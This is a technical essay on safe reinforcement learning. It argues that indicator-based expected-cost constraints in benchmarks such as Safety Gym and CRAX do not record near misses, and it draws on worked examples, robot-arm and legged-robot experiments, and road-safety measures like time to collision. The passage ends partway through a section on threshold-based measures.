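# Near misses in safe reinforcement learning: the risk that expected-cost constraints do not record

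## How safe reinforcement learning scores danger

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward, which is higher when the task is going better. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting position to a stopping point, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

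Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and some of their errors can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that starts training by flailing at random and could hit people working nearby. Safe reinforcement learning aims for good task performance without that kind of harm, both during training and after deployment. Most research in the field adds a second number at each step, called the cost, which records danger and which the agent has to keep low. In most of the standard simulators, the cost stays at zero until the agent touches an object or enters an area it should avoid, or breaks a fixed limit.

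### The constrained problem

In a Markov decision process the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, trace the framework to work by Altman from 1999 and set their agents this problem:

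$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, τ an episode that the policy produces, r and c the reward and the cost at step t, and 𝔼 the average over episodes. The episode cost is the sum of the step costs. The designer chooses the limit d, called the budget, and the expected-cost constraint requires the average episode cost to stay at or below it. The framework also allows a limit on the probability of a costly episode (a chance constraint) or on the average cost of the worst few episodes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). But *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, still describes a bound on the expected sum as the most widely adopted approach. Its version of the constraint discounts later costs.

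Many algorithms solve the problem by turning the constraint into a price. Writing J_r for the average return and J_c for the average episode cost, the Lagrangian form is

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training in effect subtracts λ from the agent's reward for every unit of cost. While the average cost exceeds the budget, the training procedure raises λ, which makes costly behavior less worthwhile. Once the average drops below the budget, λ falls and can reach zero. Ray and colleagues tested this on 18 environments with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and averaged the results on a scale where plain PPO scores 1. The Lagrangian version reduced the excess of recorded cost over the budget to 0.026, but it also reduced the return to 0.24.

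### Why the cost stands apart from the reward

A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something dangerous. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also point out that a fixed penalty places no requirement on what happens during training, even if the final policy is well behaved.

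OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

The paper also argues that a cost function should transfer between tasks better than a reward function, because a rule against striking humans holds whatever the robot is building. Its next argument is that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. The budget marks that point, whereas an ordinary trade-off between two objectives has no standard way to specify it. This second argument depends heavily on how the cost function is defined. If the cost counts only collisions,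 the saturation point seems to be zero collisions, which a careless agent can reach by luck.

Ray and colleagues start from an idea of safety that is broader than avoiding collisions. Drawing on systems safety engineering, they treat making a system safe as avoiding hazards, meaning the circumstances that lead to harm. Their description of the reward-only alternative includes a penalty for proximity to hazards. The cost in the constrained problem can also be any function of the agent's state and action, so it is narrowed to collisions only when someone writes the cost function that way.

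Ray and colleagues also address a related criticism, that the constrained approach may only move the specification problem somewhere else. The designer still has to specify the cost, and an error there can produce an unsafe agent. They list leaving certain unsafe behaviors unpenalized among the failures of hand-written specifications. Their answer to the criticism is that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. That seems right, but the costs in their own benchmark are hand-written rules that leave out close calls.

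### Contact, clearance and near misses

A hazard is an object, region or condition that harms someone or something if the agent touches or enters it. Contact is a collision with a hazard or entry into a forbidden region. Clearance is the distance between the agent's surface and the hazard's surface, and minimum clearance is its smallest value in an episode.

A near miss is an episode without contact in which a small change in the agent, the hazard or chance would have caused contact, such as the brakes responding a little later or a pedestrian standing half a step further to the left. Small clearance is an obvious but imperfect sign of a near miss. A robot arm parked two centimeters from a wall is in no danger of hitting it. A car that leaves a truck's path half a second before the truck arrives has had a very close call, even though the truck, traveling at 20 meters per second, is still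 ten meters away at that moment.

A safety margin is the distance or time that a designer makes the agent keep beyond what it needs to avoid contact. An indicator cost is 1 on each step with contact and 0 on all other steps. A proximity cost rises as the agent gets close, before any contact occurs.

### What the simulators count

Safety Gym puts a simulated robot in a cluttered arena, where it has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Five kinds of element can carry a cost. The benchmark uses "hazards" narrowly, to mean circles on the ground with no physical body, and the agent incurs a cost for being inside one. It also incurs a cost for touching or moving vases, which are fragile blocks; for touching pillars, which are fixed, or "gremlins", which move; and for pressing the wrong button. By default, all these costs are indicators. The benchmark's experiments combine them into a single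 number per step, 1 if anything unsafe happened and 0 otherwise, so narrowly missing a gremlin adds nothing.

Ray and colleagues judge a training run partly by its cost rate, the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps. They defend this measure by arguing that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal safety risk. When the cost is 1 for contact and 0 otherwise, this also assumes that agents that make contact equally often run equal risks the rest of the time. The benchmark's metrics do not test that assumption.

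The source file for these environments, *engine.py*, lists a distance threshold of 0.2 meters for gremlins, which a comment describes as a cost for "being too close". But the paper describes the gremlin rule only in terms of contact, so a designer who wants to rely on the threshold would first need to check that the cost calculation uses it.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym and kept these kinds of constraint. According to its online documentation, an agent inside a hazard region incurs a cost proportional to R − h, where R is the region's radius and h is the agent's distance from its center. With a radius of 0.3 meters, the default in Safety Gym, and a multiplier of 1, an agent 0.29 meters from the center incurs a cost of 0.01 on that step, an agent at the center incurs 0.3, and an agent at 0.31 meters incurs none. The cost under this rule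 increases only with how far the agent has intruded. However, a default setting, documented on the *base task* page, turns every step cost into 0 or 1, so a step just inside the edge incurs the same cost as a step at the center.

To apply that rule, Safety Gym's code measures distance from a single point on the robot's body, and the formula in the newer suite also refers only to the agent's distance from the center. If that distance is measured from a point inside the robot, part of the robot can be inside the region while the cost is still zero, even though the clearance, measured surface to surface as above, is already gone.

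Safety-Gymnasium assigns a cost when the agent touches a pillar, and a cost of 1 when it crosses the boundary walls of the Circle task outward. Some objects carry a cost only at higher difficulty levels. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazard regions and one vase at level 1, but the vase carries no cost, so an agent can knock it over and still finish with zero cost. Level 2 has ten hazard regions and ten vases, and the vases carry costs for contact and for velocity.

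The default cost leaves out how close the agent is to nearby objects, although the simulator has this information. The policy receives it as an observation through a simulated lidar, a sensor whose readings depend on distance. Users may change the cost formula, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page.

CRAX, which runs its physics on graphics processors to speed up training, sorts its costs into five types: hazard, velocity, height, contact (a restricted limb touching the ground) and boundary. The formulas that Tomilin and colleagues give for its eight tasks come to this:

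| Task | Step cost | Where it leaves zero |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and Push, solid hazards | Fixed amount for each hazard touched | On contact |
| Goal and Push, round regions | Grows with depth inside the region | At the region's edge |
| Goal and Push, square regions | Fixed amount for each region entered | At the region's edge |
| Circle | Hazard cost, plus a fixed amount outside the arena | At a region's edge or the boundary |
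| Pathway | Grows with the square of a foot's depth in a region, plus a charge for falling | At the region's edge, or on a fall |
| Height | Grows with height above a ceiling | At the ceiling |
| Velocity | Fixed amount above a speed limit | At the limit |
| Lift | Fixed amount for each restricted foot on the floor | On contact |
| Reach | Fixed amount for each hazard that the arm overlaps | On overlap |

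The paper's "proximity" cost for round regions is positive only inside the region, so it is not a proximity cost in the sense defined above. The formula is a constant times max(0, 1 − x/r), where x is the distance to the region's center and r is its radius. This equals zero at the edge, where x = r, and everywhere outside it, so an agent that circles the region one millimeter outside the edge incurs zero cost.

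The Velocity cost comes closest to recording danger early. Going too fast does no harm by itself, so the cost records a risky condition even without a collision. But it doesn't depend on the agent's position, so an agent that passes very close to an obstacle at low speed incurs no cost.

In Reach, a planar robot arm with two links has to touch a target among 4, 7 or 10 hazards, depending on the level, and incurs a cost when any part of it intersects a hazard. The simulator checks for intersections at discrete points along the links, so a slight overlap between two of those points could go undetected. A link that sweeps past a hazard without overlapping it incurs no cost.

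Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its episode cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. In one of their example episodes, a constrained agent steers around most but not all of the hazard regions and reaches 31 goals, compared with 33 for the unconstrained agent. A policy reported as safe has therefore kept its average cost within the limit, but it may still have made some contact with hazards and had any number of near misses.

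Driving simulators follow the same pattern. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* page sets a cost of 1 for leaving the road, hitting another vehicle or hitting an object such as a traffic cone. Tailgating and cutting in just ahead of another car add no cost. The page also lists a cost of 1 for hitting a person, but its cost function has no branch for that case, so anyone who uses MetaDrive to study pedestrians should check that the simulator records this cost. Under the page's termination rules, a crash or a departure from the road ends the episode, so the episode cost is either 0 or 1, and its average is the share of episodes that end in a recorded failure. The page of the same name for MetaUrban, an urban simulator, describes a 0/1 collision penalty in the reward, and episodes there continue after a collision.

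### Regions larger than the danger

A 0/1 indicator cost can record near misses as well as damage, because the jump from 0 to 1 doesn't have to occur at the point of harm. Suppose a machine has a radius of 0.2 meters and the designer draws a circular region of radius 0.5 meters around it, with the cost starting when the agent's surface crosses the line. An agent that has just crossed is within 0.3 meters of the machine but hasn't touched it. The simulator records a cost of 1 for contact with the forbidden region, though the event may be only a near miss with the machine. OpenAI's announcement mentions a rule of this kind for the factory arm, which is to shut the robot down whenever a human gets too close.

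The *Core Concepts* page in the documentation for MASA, a library for safe reinforcement learning, shows explicitly that the designer chooses what incurs a cost. The user first defines labels for the agent's situation, such as "near_obstacle" and "speeding", and then writes a function that turns labels into a cost. A cost of 1 for "near_obstacle" is still binary, just like a cost of 1 for a crash.

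Safety Gym's hazard circles contain no object, so anyone who uses the benchmark as a model of a real robot has to decide whether entering a circle represents an injury or a close call. If the circle represents the dangerous object itself, an episode cost of zero means that the agent avoided contact by an unknown distance, but if it represents a wide border around the object, the agent stayed at least the width of that border away. Interpreting a reported zero therefore requires knowing the size of both the circle and the object assumed to be inside it.

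Even with a wide border, a flat cost does not distinguish between distances inside it. In the machine example, a step at 29 centimeters and a step at one centimeter both cost 1, so the cost gives an agent that has already crossed the border no reason to prefer the greater distance.

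## Why a policy that skirts hazards passes as safe

A policy that keeps almost no clearance can get the same safety score as one that keeps plenty. This can happen in four ways. The cost may be the same at every distance short of contact. Contact may be possible but not have occurred in the test episodes. Contacts may occur and be counted, but the average cost may stay within the budget. Or the simulator may have less noise or smaller obstacles than the place where the agent will work. A designer needs to tell these apart because a fix for one may not help with another. For example, running more test episodes does not correct a simulator that has too little noise.

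### Two robots and a machine

Suppose that robots A and B carry parcels past the same machine. A's planned path leaves 8 centimeters of clearance and B's leaves 20. Neither robot follows its path exactly. In the simulator, the sideways error at the moment of passing has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, so A touches the machine only if it strays toward it by more than four standard deviations. For a planned clearance m and a standard deviation σ,

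$$P(\text{contact}) = \Phi(-m/\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In deployment the floor is less even and the standard deviation turns out to be 4 centimeters. The contact probabilities per pass are then:

| Robot | Simulation (σ = 2 cm) | Deployment (σ = 4 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| A, 8 cm planned clearance | 0.00003 | 0.023 |
| B, 20 cm planned clearance | Below 10⁻²³ | 0.0000003 |

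Suppose each pass is one episode and contact has a cost of 1, so the average episode cost equals the contact probability. The budget is 0.01, or one contact per hundred passes. The tester runs 1,000 simulated passes with each robot. A has a 97% chance of finishing all 1,000 without contact, and B is practically certain to. So both robots most likely have a recorded cost of zero and satisfy the constraint. In deployment, A touches the machine about 23 times per 1,000 passes, more than twice what the budget allows, while B touches it about once in 3.5 million passes.

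### A cost that is flat outside contact

The robots already differ clearly in the 1,000 simulated passes. About 23 of A's passes bring it within 4 centimeters of the machine, and one or two bring it within 2 centimeters. B would have to stray by eight standard deviations to come within 4 centimeters, so it almost certainly never does. An indicator cost discards this information, because a pass at 1 centimeter and a pass at 1 meter both have a cost of zero. Tightening the budget doesn't help, since a recorded cost of zero satisfies any budget.

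A cost based on a more sophisticated definition of danger can still be zero for near misses. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains a simulated car to steer around obstacles in emergencies. Its cost comes from reachability analysis, which uses the car's dynamics to work out which states still allow it to avoid a collision. The car can therefore incur a cost before it hits anything, which is an improvement on a collision flag. But the cost is zero everywhere inside the learned safe set and rises only after the car has left it, so a car with barely enough road left to swerve incurs the same cost as a car with plenty.

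To distinguish such cases, the designer has to change the cost itself, so that it starts to rise while the agent is still safe.

### Contacts that the test episodes missed

In the simulator, A touches the machine on average once in about 32,000 passes, so 1,000 passes are too few to show this rate. A test with 128 episodes, the number Tomilin and colleagues use in their benchmark, would have only a 0.4% chance of catching a contact, assuming one pass per episode.

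How much this matters depends on the contact rate the designer can tolerate. After a thousand passes without contact, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate in the simulator is below about 0.003, which is good enough for a budget of 0.01. But if the machine can maim someone, the designer may accept only one contact in 100,000 passes. A's contact rate is three times that limit even in the simulator, yet A will most likely finish the test without a contact.

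Some designers respond by counting a more common event. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies cars merging onto a highway and bases its cost on the distance to the nearest vehicle. The stated reason is that collisions are rare in short simulations, while states with too little separation occur often enough to show whether safety has changed. Low separation is a valid measure of safety only if it correlates with collisions, which designers have to check separately.

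Rare contacts are also a problem during training. *AutoCost* (2023) compares indicator costs with sparse rewards, a well-known difficulty in reinforcement learning, because the agent gets no guidance until it happens upon the event. Ray and colleagues similarly point out that algorithms that neither model their environment nor reuse stored experience have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. An agent that has become fairly good at avoiding contact therefore seems to get less and less information about how narrowly it is doing so.

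Testing on more episodes, or on deliberately difficult ones, helps catch contacts that would otherwise be missed. These measures do not remove the flat cost, and they would be unnecessary if it were the only problem.

### Contacts that the budget covers

Any cost budget above zero permits some contact with hazards. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so an agent can act unsafely 2.5% of the time and still satisfy the constraint. The average also does not show how the cost is spread over episodes. Ten episodes with 25 unsafe steps each have the same average as nine episodes with none and one with 250.

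The best policy under the constraint usually uses its whole budget, so a well-trained agent is unlikely to stay far below it. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the budget d, then every policy that is optimal under the constraint has an average cost of exactly d.

The proof starts from a policy whose average cost is below the budget d. It takes the frequencies with which that policy visits each state and chooses each action there, and blends in a small share of the frequencies from a policy that maximizes reward without the constraint. Average reward and average cost both change in proportion to the share, so reward goes up, and cost stays within the budget if the share is small enough. The original policy, which left some of its budget unused, therefore wasn't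 optimal.

The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. It extends to neural networks only when the network can represent an optimal policy, and it describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Fan and colleagues say that standard gradient methods often settle below the cost limit. They regard this as a shortcoming, and their algorithm adds a component to each update that raises the average cost toward the limit whenever the policy is below it. On a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, their algorithm earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and tracked the limit more closely. When the cost counts contacts, the algorithm in effect trains the agent to make as many contacts, on average, as the limit allows.

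Robot A is overcautious by this standard. Suppose the direct route hits the machine, every centimeter of detour reduces the reward, and the robot chooses one fixed clearance. Under a budget of 0.01, the best clearance in the simulator is then 4.7 centimeters, where the error causes contact in 1% of passes. Cutting the budget a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises the best clearance only to 7.4 centimeters. A designer worried mainly about a few very bad episodes can limit the probability of contact or the cost of the worst episodes instead of the average cost, but those limits still need a cost that reflects the danger.

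### A simulator with too little noise

Suppose the tester has unlimited computing time and finds A's simulated contact rate exactly. The rate is 0.00003, which is correct for the simulator but almost useless for the factory. Doubling the standard deviation multiplies A's contact rate by about 700, because a contact at 8 centimeters lies far out in the tail of the simulated error, where the probability is very sensitive to the spread.

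The same problem arises when an obstacle is larger than its model. If the real machine extends 4 centimeters further than the simulated one, A's clearance shrinks to 4 centimeters, and its contact probability is 0.023 even with the original error of 2 centimeters. B still has 16 centimeters, or eight standard deviations. B's clearance protects it against either mistake in the simulator without anyone having to predict which one would occur.

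### Why training reduces clearance

The example so far has simply assumed that A passes close to the machine. Training tends to produce this behavior whenever clearance costs something and earns nothing. Let each centimeter of planned clearance cost k units of reward, through a longer path or higher energy use, and let each contact cost λ. Leaving everything else aside, the average result for a robot with clearance m is

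$$J(m) = -k\,m - \lambda\,\Phi(-m/\sigma)$$

In a simulator without noise, the second term is zero for any positive clearance, so the robot does best by reducing m until it almost touches the machine. With noise, the best clearance is the one at which another centimeter would save as much in expected penalties as it costs in detour:

$$m^* = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\lambda}{k\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

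This holds when the penalty is large enough for the expression under the root to be positive. The best clearance is roughly proportional to the noise in training, but it grows very slowly with the penalty. With σ = 2 centimeters and a penalty equal to the reward the robot would lose by adding 100 centimeters of clearance, the best clearance is 4.9 centimeters. Multiplying the penalty by 50 increases it to only 7.4 centimeters.

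A Lagrangian algorithm lowers the penalty once the average cost is within the budget, so the policy has less incentive to keep its distance from hazards as contacts become rare, even if near misses are still common.

Comparisons between trained agents can reinforce the effect. Ray and colleagues propose ranking one agent above another, when both satisfy the constraint, if it has a higher return and no higher cost rate over training. Tomilin and colleagues similarly award a "win" in each environment to the algorithm with the highest reward among those that stay under the cost limit. If two agents have both recorded zero cost throughout training, the one that earns a higher return by taking a shorter route ranks first.

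Researchers who train walking robots have seen the same tendency. In *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots*, Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) found that their four-legged robot tended to step close to edges on difficult obstacles to save energy. They describe this as risky and say it transfers badly to real settings, so they added a penalty for any foot contact within 5 centimeters of an edge. *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) reports that a two-legged robot tends to exploit the edge in tasks such as leaping, which makes it sensitive to motor error.

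Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, measured the consequences on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. They trained it in simulation with and without a penalty that applies when part of a foot enters the zone around a sharp edge. They also measured how much of the foot's area the ground supported on landing, which serves here as a rough equivalent of clearance. Each cell gives the result with the penalty first, then without it:

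| Terrain | Success in simulation | Share of foot supported | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, going up | 100% / 100% | 0.77 / 0.68 | 10 of 10 / 8 of 10 |
| Stairs, going down | 99.95% / 99.82% | 0.67 / 0.50 | 10 of 10 / 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | 100% / 99.94% | 0.84 / 0.21 | 8 of 10 / 3 of 10 |

On these terrains, the simulated success rates reveal almost none of the risk. Without the penalty, the robot crossed the simulated gap with about a fifth of its foot on solid ground and almost always succeeded, but the real robot failed in seven of ten trials. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulator's simplified contact physics, since real feet slip unpredictably on edges. On a fourth terrain, a small box, the penalty did make a difference to the simulated success rate (99.1% against 93.2%), but they list no real trials for it.

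The real robot did better with the penalty on all three terrains, but ten trials per terrain is a small sample. Both versions used ordinary reward training, so the experiment shows the effect of poor information in the simulator rather than a failure of an expected-cost constraint.

### An arm that learned to skim the pillars

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested the clearance argument more directly, using a simulated seven-joint robot arm, the Franka Emika Panda. The arm must move its hand to a goal beyond two upright pillars, and the straight line to every goal runs through at least one of them. The policy receives the hand's position and velocity and the goal's location, but no information about the pillars. It can learn roughly where they are because their standard positions are the same in every episode, although each pillar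 drifts by up to 15 millimeters. Hao trained the policies with pillars 30 millimeters in radius, then tested them with radii of up to 55 millimeters.

The reward favors approaching and reaching the goal. It subtracts 0.05 on every step, which makes detours expensive, and 0.2 on every step that the hand spends inside a pillar. One version also has a proximity term, which Hao takes from the artificial potential field, a classical planning method in which obstacles repel the robot. For a horizontal clearance x of less than 80 millimeters, the term subtracts

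$$1.5\left(\frac{80 - x}{80}\right)^2$$

for each pillar. It is zero at 80 millimeters and reaches 1.5 at the pillar's surface. Hao trained each version with PPO 30 times, from different random seeds.

The minimum clearance at the training radius averaged 9.6 millimeters without the proximity term and 47.9 millimeters with it. Hao measures clearance from a point on the hand, so the distance between surfaces would be smaller. The main outcome is the safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm reaches the goal without a collision. At the training radius, the rate was 92.5% without the term and 94.3% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the largest radius, the rate was 9.5% without the term and 89.4% with it.

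At the training radius, the collision rate was 6.5% without the proximity term and zero with it, so counting collisions there would have given some warning. It would have given none when Hao switched to TD3, another learning algorithm. The 20 TD3 policies trained without the term had a safe success rate of 100% at the training radius, with an average clearance of 8.3 millimeters. At the largest radius, their safe success rate was 5.1%.

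The policy doesn't observe the pillars, so the hand follows the same path whatever their size, and each millimeter added to the radius removes a millimeter of clearance. The increase of 25 millimeters reduces the 47.9-millimeter clearance to 22.9, while the 9.6-millimeter clearance is gone by the time the radius reaches 40. The proximity term therefore gives the arm a fixed buffer that happens to be wider than the change in the test, not an ability to adapt to larger pillars.

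Hao also checked whether the policies skimmed the pillars because they lacked information about them. Policies that received the pillars' positions and the current clearance, but had no proximity term, still collided in 13.5% of episodes at the training radius and 83.1% at the largest. With the term, the rate never exceeded 1.2%. Knowing the distance to a pillar seems to make little difference when the reward gives the agent no reason to stay farther away. Hao suggests that the collision penalty may have been too low to make detours worthwhile, but did not test this explanation.

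An obvious alternative to a proximity term is to make collisions more expensive. Hao retrained the version without the term using 25 and 50 times the original penalty:

| Penalty per step in a pillar | Runs | Clearance at 30 mm radius | Safe success at 30 mm | Safe success at 40 mm | Safe success at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
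| 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.2, plus proximity term | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The larger of the two penalties helped a little, but unreliably. Only 2 of its 10 policies had a safe success rate of at least 50% at the largest radius, compared with all 30 of the policies with the proximity term. This fits the argument above that the best clearance hardly changes with the penalty. In Hao's task, a collision penalty can also increase clearance only so far, because the pillars drift by no more than 15 millimeters. A path that avoids every position they can reach never incurs the penalty, so raising it further can't move the path farther away.

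With the extra clearance, the average path grew from 0.48 to 0.57 meters, or about 19%, and 5.7% of episodes at the training radius ended without the arm reaching its goal. The amount of clearance depends on settings the designer has to choose. When Hao halved the term's range to 40 millimeters, the clearance dropped to about 25 millimeters and the collision rate at the largest radius rose to 42%. Doubling the term's weight produced 68 millimeters of clearance, but 3 of 10 runs never learned to reach the goal.

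The experiment has serious limits, most of which Hao states. It covers one simulated task with pillars in fixed places, and it ignores collisions with the rest of the arm. The pillars are not solid, so the hand can pass through one, incur a small penalty and still reach the goal. Hao made them passable because, in early runs where a collision ended the episode, policies without the proximity term collided every time and learned nothing useful. But such lightly penalized collisions probably make the decline at larger radii look steeper than it would with solid pillars.

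For safe reinforcement learning, the most important gap is that Hao tested no constrained algorithm. The runs with a higher penalty come closest, since a Lagrangian algorithm also works by raising the penalty for contact. At a penalty of 10, the collision rate at the training radius fell to 1.0%. If the budget were one colliding episode in a hundred, a Lagrangian algorithm would raise the penalty little, if at all, beyond that point. The policies trained at that penalty reached only 18% safe success at the largest radius. A constraint on collisions alone probably would not do much better, but this experiment cannot confirm that.

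### When the average already counts near misses

Someone who favors expected-cost constraints can object that an exact average already counts every near miss in proportion to its risk. The constraint applies to the average over all possible episodes, not only the ones that happened. A robot that habitually passes close to a machine is more likely to touch it, which raises its expected cost even if every pass so far has gone well. In the simulator, A's expected cost is 0.00003 and B's is practically zero. On this view, the indicator cost isn't really flat, because averaging over noise makes it a smooth function of the planned clearance.

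The objection is correct when the designer knows the true probabilities and can compute the average from them. Fan and colleagues note that a constrained problem with a known model can be solved exactly by linear programming. If the real error were also 2 centimeters and a contact rate of 0.01 were acceptable, A would be safe enough, and making it follow B's route would be a waste. A near miss causes no injury by itself, but it matters because of the contacts it makes likely.

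Most training, however, estimates the average from samples. Ray and colleagues update their simpler robots from batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. If each episode contained one pass by robot A, about 999 batches in 1,000 would contain no contact. Every recorded cost in such a batch is zero, so the data provide no basis for favoring a distance of 20 centimeters over 8, even though the true average cost changes smoothly with distance.

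Replacing the missing data with a learned model of the environment doesn't necessarily help. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample with two actions and a budget of zero. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The model's data happen to contain no unsafe events, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one for its reward. When the real cost exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises the penalty weight on cost, but any weight multiplied by a predicted cost of zero is still zero, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action. Robot A's situation is harder still, because nearly all of its real passes would also have zero cost, and there would be no reason to raise the weight.

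The objection fails if the simulator is inaccurate, even if the tester computes the average perfectly. Under a budget of 0.01, the policy that scores best in the simulator gives the robot 4.7 centimeters of clearance, for a simulated contact rate of exactly 1%. With an error of 4 centimeters, the robot touches the machine in about 12% of passes. More samples from the simulator would only make the estimate of the 1% rate more precise.

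The designer can partly fix this by building uncertainty about the real world into the simulator, a technique called domain randomization. Hao didn't vary the pillars' radius during training, because the aim was to test the policy on sizes absent from training. In the parcel example, suppose that half of the simulated passes use an error of 2 centimeters and half use 4. A's average contact probability is then 0.011, just over the budget, and 1,000 passes would contain about 11 contacts. B still satisfies the constraint easily. But the result depends on the designer's guess about how often the larger error occurs. If it applies to only one pass in ten, A's average is 0.0023 and A satisfies the constraint again.

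## Choosing a measure of how close the agent came

Robot A's close passes in the simulator were useful evidence of its risk. To keep such evidence, a designer has to record how close the agent came on every pass, including those without contact. Distance, the obvious measure, can mislead, as in the earlier examples of the truck and the parked robot arm.

Road-safety researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, because crashes at any one place are usually too rare to study quickly. They infer crash risk from surrogate safety measures, which are quantities they can observe without a crash. Engineers who test automated vehicles often call these criticality metrics. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) compares 43 of them. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) sort such measures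 into four families, based on time, distance, deceleration and energy.

Most of these measures describe a single moment, so the designer must also choose how to summarize an episode. The review mentions minimums, maximums, averages, quantiles and sums, and concludes that nobody can yet name one that is best for every purpose. The worst value in the episode is a sensible default for finding near misses, because an average over ten uneventful minutes can hide one very close call.

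### Minimum clearance

The simplest measure is the minimum clearance of the episode, where d(t) is the clearance at time t:

$$c_{\min} = \min_t \, d(t)$$

For two round bodies, d is the distance between their centers minus both radii. Minimum clearance requires no prediction of motion and works for both fixed and moving obstacles, but it does require correct shapes (a robot carrying a tray is wider than the robot alone) and frequent readings. If the gap between two bodies closes at 2 meters per second and the simulator records their positions ten times a second, the gap can change by 20 centimeters between readings, and the simulator may not record the closest moment.

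A clearance in centimeters is hard to interpret without knowing how far the agent tends to stray from its intended path. Dividing the clearance by the distance the agent is expected to stray gives a number that designers can compare across tasks.

Clearance does not account for speed. A robot that passes 8 centimeters from someone's hand has the same clearance at 0.1 meters per second as at 2. If it then swerves toward the hand, the person has 0.8 seconds to react at the slower speed and 0.04 seconds at the faster one.

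### Time to collision

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed a danger scale for traffic events, so that researchers could detect near misses by measuring them. The unit of the scale was the time until the two vehicles would collide. This quantity, time to collision (TTC), is now one of the most widely used surrogate safety measures. For one vehicle following another,

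$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

when the follower is faster, and TTC is infinite otherwise. The formula assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed and course.

The gap used to calculate time to collision (TTC) runs from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani, 2022) therefore subtracts the leader's length from the distance between the two fronts. The formula printed in *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a benchmark of driving scenarios written by language models, divides the difference between the vehicles' positions by the closing speed, without subtracting a length. If those positions are the centers of two cars 5 meters long, a difference of 10 meters leaves a gap of only 5 meters. At a closing speed of 5 meters per second,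 the formula gives a TTC of 2 seconds when the true value is 1 second.

Time to collision (TTC) improves on clearance by taking speed into account. A driver closing a 10-meter gap at 5 meters per second and a driver closing a 40-meter gap at 20 meters per second both have a TTC of 2 seconds. They have the same time to notice the danger, but the second driver has to brake harder because they have more speed to lose.

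A more serious weakness, which Guo and colleagues point out, is that TTC treats a follower no faster than the leader as safe at any distance. If two cars are 15 meters apart and both traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h), the closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and gives no warning before the leader brakes. Suppose the leader then brakes at 6 meters per second squared, and the follower brakes just as hard after a reaction time of 1 second. The gap shrinks by 3 meters during that second. From then on the follower is 6 meters per second faster, so it closes the remaining 12 meters and hits the leader 2 seconds later.

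TTC can also jump when the danger has barely changed. According to the review, a slight turn by one vehicle may remove the predicted collision, and TTC then goes from a low value to infinity. Infinite values make averages useless, so designers who want an average often use 1/TTC, which is zero when nothing is getting closer.

### Time spent below a threshold

The lowest TTC in an episode does not show how long the danger lasted. Two extensions add duration, using a threshold τ that the designer chooses. Time exposed TTC (TET) is the total time for which TTC stays at or below τ. Time integrated TTC (TIT) also counts how far below τ it is:

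$$\text{TIT} = \int \max\big(0,\; \tau - \text{TTC}(t)\big)\,dt$$

These measures can rank episodes in opposite orders. Suppose that the threshold is 3 seconds and that TTC stays above it except during one interval in each of three episodes:

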